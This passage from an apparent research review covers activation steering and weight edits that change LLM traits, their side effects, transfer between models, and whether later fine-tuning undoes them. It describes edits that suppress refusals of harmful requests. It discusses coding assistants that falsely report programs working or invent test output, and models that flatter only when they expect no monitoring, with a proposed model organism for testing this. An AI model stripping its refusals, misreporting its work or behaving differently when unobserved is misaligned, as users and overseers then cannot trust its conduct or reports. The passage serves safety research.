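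All three vectors may contain a shared direction for bad behavior, but this doesn't explain the asymmetry, because to first order the overlap between two vectors is a dot product, which is the same in both directions. The size of the edits may explain some of it. In Llama, the hallucination edit changed 17 layers with a coefficient of 0.03, while the evil edit changed 6 layers with a coefficient of 0.04. The number of layers times the coefficient is therefore 0.51 for hallucination and 0.24 for evil. In Qwen, the figures are 0.50 and 0.24, so by this measure the hallucination edit was roughly twice as large in both models. Hallucination scores near 100 can also hide a real weakening of the trait.

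Another interpretation is that subtraction makes the model resist prompts that ask for bad behavior. Each vector comes from a contrast between such prompts and their opposites, so it could include a general willingness to obey requests for bad behavior.

The hallucination edit may also teach the model to admit ignorance or decline to answer, and the judge would find little evil or sycophancy in such replies. Removing malice need not stop a model from inventing facts. This would explain the asymmetry without assuming that the traits share a bad direction.

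In Qwen, the hallucination edit lowered coherence on the evil prompts only from 89.4 to 88.1, so incoherence can't explain the results. In Llama, coherence fell from 90.7 to 74.2, so some of the drop in evil may reflect less coherent answers.

Two further tests would separate these explanations. Researchers could ask the edited model to play a harmless character, such as a pirate. If it refuses or ignores the instruction, the edit has weakened obedience to prompts in general. They could also add the hallucination vector without a system prompt and measure the model's evil score, which should rise if the vector contains a shared bad direction. Perin and colleagues report no scores for other traits after adding a vector. Until someone runs these tests, a shared direction is only one of several plausible explanations.

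Research on activations suggests that traits partly overlap. Nadaf found a persona component common to several domains and removed it from a misaligned model during text generation. This eliminated about a third of the misalignment, so most of the misbehavior didn't depend on the component at that stage. *Playing Devil's Advocate* reduced sycophancy using vectors for general roles that weren't designed for that purpose.

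More careful steering can separate related behaviors. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* reports that three models had layers where steering one behavior, such as flattering praise, changed that behavior at least three times as much as the others tested. A vector built from a looser mixture of sycophantic answers can still change several of these behaviors at once. The side effects in Perin and colleagues' experiment may therefore depend on the choice of examples and layers.

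Side effects may also depend on how one computes the vector. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of side effects from activation steering, compares two ways of extracting a direction for invented facts in Llama 3.1. One also reduced a second kind of hallucination, while the other made it worse. Steering refusal consistently affected social behaviors too. Applying the vector only to selected inputs often reduced side effects with little loss of the intended effect. The strength of a weight edit also varies with the input, so it might gain some of the same benefit, but only if it is strong on the right inputs.

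A table of three traits is too small to show which behaviors an edit endangers. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses a much larger one, covering 67 behaviors in two Gemma models and one Qwen model. Each entry is a slope that describes how fast one behavior changes as the steering of another gets stronger:

$$M_{ij} = \text{average change in behavior } j \text{ per unit of steering toward behavior } i$$

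A slope is more informative than a score at a single coefficient because it separates overlap between two traits from the effect of a larger edit. The same measurement would work for weight edits if the slope were measured against the size of the weight change. It should include refusals, which Perin and colleagues did not test after their edits, even though they warn that harmless-looking edits may weaken a model's safety training.

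### Models built on the same base

Moving a vector to another model is easiest if both models come from the same base. Sun and colleagues added their English personality vectors to models that other training had turned into historical or fictional characters, Korean and Chinese speakers, and a system that can interpret images. All of these came from the same Llama 3.1 model as the vectors. For the characters, the formula was

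$$\theta = \theta_{\text{Llama}} + 0.6\,\tau_{\text{character}} + 1.4\,\tau_{\text{personality}}$$

A model playing Beethoven scored 2.4 out of 5 for extraversion. With the high-extraversion vector added, it scored 3.9, denied being shy and described itself as a social butterfly. The merge also reduced the character training to 60% of its full strength, which would move the score toward the original Llama's 2.8. That can explain only a small part of the rise, but a merge without the personality vector would have shown how much.

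The extraversion scores for the two language models show that transfer was uneven:

| Model | Low-extraversion vector | No personality vector | High-extraversion vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 1.95 | 2.80 | 4.48 |
| Korean | 3.00 | 3.15 | 4.44 |
| Chinese | 2.13 | 2.25 | 3.75 |

The high vector raised extraversion by 1.29 points in the Korean model and 1.50 in the Chinese one, not far below the 1.68 in the original model. The low vector lowered it by only 0.15 and 0.12, compared with 0.85 in the original model. The Korean merge used a coefficient of 1.4, while the original result corresponds to a coefficient of 1, so the vectors lost more strength than the scores show.

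Subtracting the low result from the high one also removes anything the two merges share, such as the weaker language training. Half that difference is 1.27 points in the original model, 0.72 in the Korean model and 0.81 in the Chinese model. Personality did transfer, but part of the high vector's success came from a change that both vectors produced.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the vectors encode underlying personality and not just English vocabulary. The effect on a Korean questionnaire supports this, at least for extraversion. But the Korean model started with the same internal organization as the model that supplied the vector, so the result doesn't show that personality has a similar direction in unrelated models.

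The vision model was tested on 200 images that Flickr users with extreme personality scores had liked. Ten people judged which of two opposed models, such as high and low extraversion, wrote more favorably about each image. They tended to choose the model whose personality matched that of the user who had liked the image. The merges slightly reduced instruction following in Korean and image understanding in the vision model.

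### Models with different pretraining

Two models can have the same architecture and still use their weights differently. In *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, Son, Jung and colleagues (2026) moved vectors for eight image tasks between two such CLIP models, trained on different image collections. Adding the vectors directly lowered average accuracy from 62.2% to 54.2%.

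They looked for a translation between the models. Under plain gradient descent, the change in a weight matrix is a sum over training steps of

$$-\eta_t\,g_t^\top x_t$$

where $\eta_t$ is the step size, $x_t$ is the layer's input and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output, both written as rows. A useful translation must therefore convert inputs and output gradients from one model's coordinates to the other's. Son and colleagues ran both models on the same examples and found the rotations $R_{\text{in}}$ and $R_{\text{out}}$ that best matched the two sets of inputs and the two sets of gradients. The transferred vector is

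$$\tau_B = R_{\text{out}}^\top\,\tau_A\,R_{\text{in}}$$

For example, if the first feature in model A corresponds to the third in model B, the rotation moves the weight changes for that feature to the third position. Unlike a reordering, the rotation can also spread one feature over several positions.

With five labeled examples per class, average accuracy was:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Target model, no edit | 62.2% |
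| Vector added directly | 54.2% |
| Reordering units to match | 63.7% |
| Matching activations only | 68.9% |
| Masking by gradient sign | 70.8% |
| Rotating inputs and output gradients | 80.0% |
| Fine-tuning the target model | 92.9% |

Rotation recovered about 58% of the gain from fine-tuning. Translating only the inputs left accuracy slightly below that of the unedited model, so matching the output side is essential.

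The masking method comes from Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*. They compute the gradient $g$ of the target model's loss on a few labeled examples and keep a weight change only if it has the same sign as $-g$. Suppose the source vector is (2, −3, 1) and the gradient is (−0.5, −0.2, 0.4). To first order, adding the whole vector changes the loss by

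$$(-0.5)(2) + (-0.2)(-3) + (0.4)(1) = 0$$

Only the first entry passes the mask. Adding (2, 0, 0) changes the loss by −1, an improvement.

To first order, a small enough masked edit cannot increase the loss. This guarantee comes entirely from the target model's gradient and would also hold for a masked random vector, so it doesn't show that the source vector contributed anything. However, Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues report better results than from fine-tuning on the same few examples, which suggests that the source vector did contribute.

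Both methods are promising for image classification and have had some success with T5 language models. Using 50 examples, Son and colleagues transferred a vector from a large T5 model to a smaller one and raised average accuracy on five language tasks from 54.7% to 67.0%. Neither group tested a behavioral trait. Correct labels give a clear gradient for a classification task, but a gradient from sycophantic answers would also reflect their style and subject matter. If the transfer preserved style better than sycophancy, the resulting trait vector would be misleading.

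For traits, building a new vector for each model is usually easier than transferring one from another model. Perin and colleagues repeated their training-free method on a small Gemma 4 model and a 14-billion-parameter Ministral 3 model, and raised evil scores from zero to 84.0 and 68.5, respectively. Sycophancy rose from below 5 to above 90 in both. The method also worked for harmless traits, raising humor from almost zero to 79.2 in Llama and 88.4 in Qwen. These results show that the method generalizes to other models and traits, but they don't show that one model's vector works in another. Because new vectors are so easy to build, transfer would be useful mainly when the new model can't produce examples of the trait.

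### Later fine-tuning

An edit can also wear off when someone trains the model again. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested this in five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion weights. They computed a direction $d$ of length 1 from activations and wrote it into the matrices that feed the residual stream:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - a\,dd^\top W$$

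With $a = 1$, the matrix no longer writes anything along $d$. A negative $a$ amplifies what it already writes there. Glass and colleagues used a positive $a$ to suppress refusals, with values below 1 in two of the models, and a negative $a$ to make answers shorter.

They then trained all the weights in one of two ways. Supervised fine-tuning ran for 1,024 steps on OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset in which they estimate that 0.1% of the answers are refusals. RLHF ran for about 420 steps on prompts from an Anthropic dataset. The averages over the five models were:

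| Stage | Refusals of harmful requests | Answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90% | 107.8 |
| After the edit | 6% | 60.7 |
| Edit, then supervised fine-tuning | 61% | 68.6 |
| Edit, then RLHF | 7% | 59.4 |

The edit against refusals lost an average of 69% of its effect under supervised fine-tuning and 2% under RLHF. After supervised fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B kept 56% of the effect, while SOLAR 10.7B kept none. All three Llama models kept their shorter answers, but SOLAR's answers returned to their original length.

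Glass and colleagues argue that edits fade when later training works against them. This explanation fits the average results, since OpenOrca contains some refusals but little that specifically rewards long answers. It doesn't explain why SOLAR lost both edits. Glass and colleagues didn't test the explanation directly by varying the share of refusals in the data.

They warn against treating the results as a comparison of supervised training and RLHF, since the data and settings differed. One likely reason for the gap is that RLHF rewards only answers the model generates. The edited models hardly ever refused and were rarely given harmful prompts, so RLHF had few refusals to reward, whereas supervised training supplied them directly.

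### Recovery without reversing the edit

Refusals returned although the edit was still almost entirely present in the weights. If $E$ is the original edit and $U$ is the change from later training, the reversed share is

$$-\frac{\langle U, E\rangle}{\|E\|^2}$$

where the numerator multiplies the two changes entry by entry and adds up the results. Complete reversal would give 1. Across 20 runs the average was 0.0009 and the highest value was 0.0079. Models that recovered more of their old behavior did not restore significantly more of the edited direction.

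Glass and colleagues infer that training works around the edit rather than reversing it, which is probably right. In the Llama models, the edit against refusals erased everything that the matrices wrote along $d$, and supervised training recovered, on average, about 1% of the strength removed. This tiny reversal is less surprising than it sounds, because ordinary fine-tuning changes weights only slightly and could hardly reverse an edit of that size. The more interesting result is that such small changes were enough to bring refusals back.

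A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Let the log-odds of refusing be

$$4w_1 + 20w_2 - 2$$

and start with $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$. The log-odds are 2, so the model refuses 88% of the time. Setting $w_1$ to 0 lowers this to 12%. Gradient descent then changes each weight in proportion to its effect, so $w_2$ moves five times as far as $w_1$. When $w_1$ reaches 0.04 and $w_2$ reaches 0.19, the model refuses 88% of the time again. The behavior has recovered fully, but the edited weight has regained only 4% of its loss.

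Checking that an edit is still in the weights therefore doesn't confirm that it still works, so someone has to test the model's behavior after every further round of training. Glass and colleagues suspect that repeating the edit along the same direction would fail, because the recovered behavior no longer depends on that direction, but they did not test this.

The study's edits rescale existing activity along a direction, so its figures may not apply to task vectors or contrastive weight vectors. It also doesn't compare the edited models with models trained to refuse less or answer briefly. Those models might have changed just as much under later training, so the results don't show that weight edits are less durable than ordinary fine-tuning.

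The later changes likely to undo an edit will differ by trait. *Playing Devil's Advocate* cites earlier evidence that sycophancy emerges during RLHF. If raters reward agreement, further RLHF could restore sycophancy after subtraction, even though further RLHF left the edit against refusals almost intact. Compression could also undo an edit. Glass and colleagues cite work in which quantization, which stores weights with less precision, brought back knowledge that a model had supposedly unlearned. Rounding could also erase the parts of a trait vector that consist of very small weight changes.

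### Long tasks and concealed behavior

None of these studies tests edited models on long tasks, in which a model might search the web, run code and act on the results over many steps. Perin and colleagues limited answers to 1,000 tokens, and Glass and colleagues judged refusals from at most the first 100 tokens. During a long task, much of the text a model processes is code, error messages and search results, which hardly resemble the chat answers used to build the vectors. An edit whose effect depends on the input could weaken on such text or change behavior in the wrong direction.

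The traits would also look different in a coding assistant. A sycophantic one might report that a program works because the user expects it to, and a hallucinating one might invent the output of a test it never ran. A judge that sees only the final message could miss both. Small losses of ability would matter more in tasks with many steps. If an edit lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 98%, the chance of completing 50 steps without an error falls from 61% to 36%.

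Concealment is a harder problem because every vector here comes from visible behavior. Perin and colleagues kept an example only if the judge recognized the trait in it, so they built their vectors without examples of a model hiding the trait. Subtracting such a vector might remove open flattery but leave a model's tendency to flatter when it expects no one to check.

One could test how far an edit generalizes with a model organism trained to be sycophantic only when its prompt suggests that nobody is monitoring the conversation. After subtracting a vector built from open sycophancy, a researcher would measure sycophancy both when the prompt suggests monitoring and when it suggests none. Only the second measurement would test whether the edit worked, because the model would show little sycophancy under apparent monitoring even before the edit.
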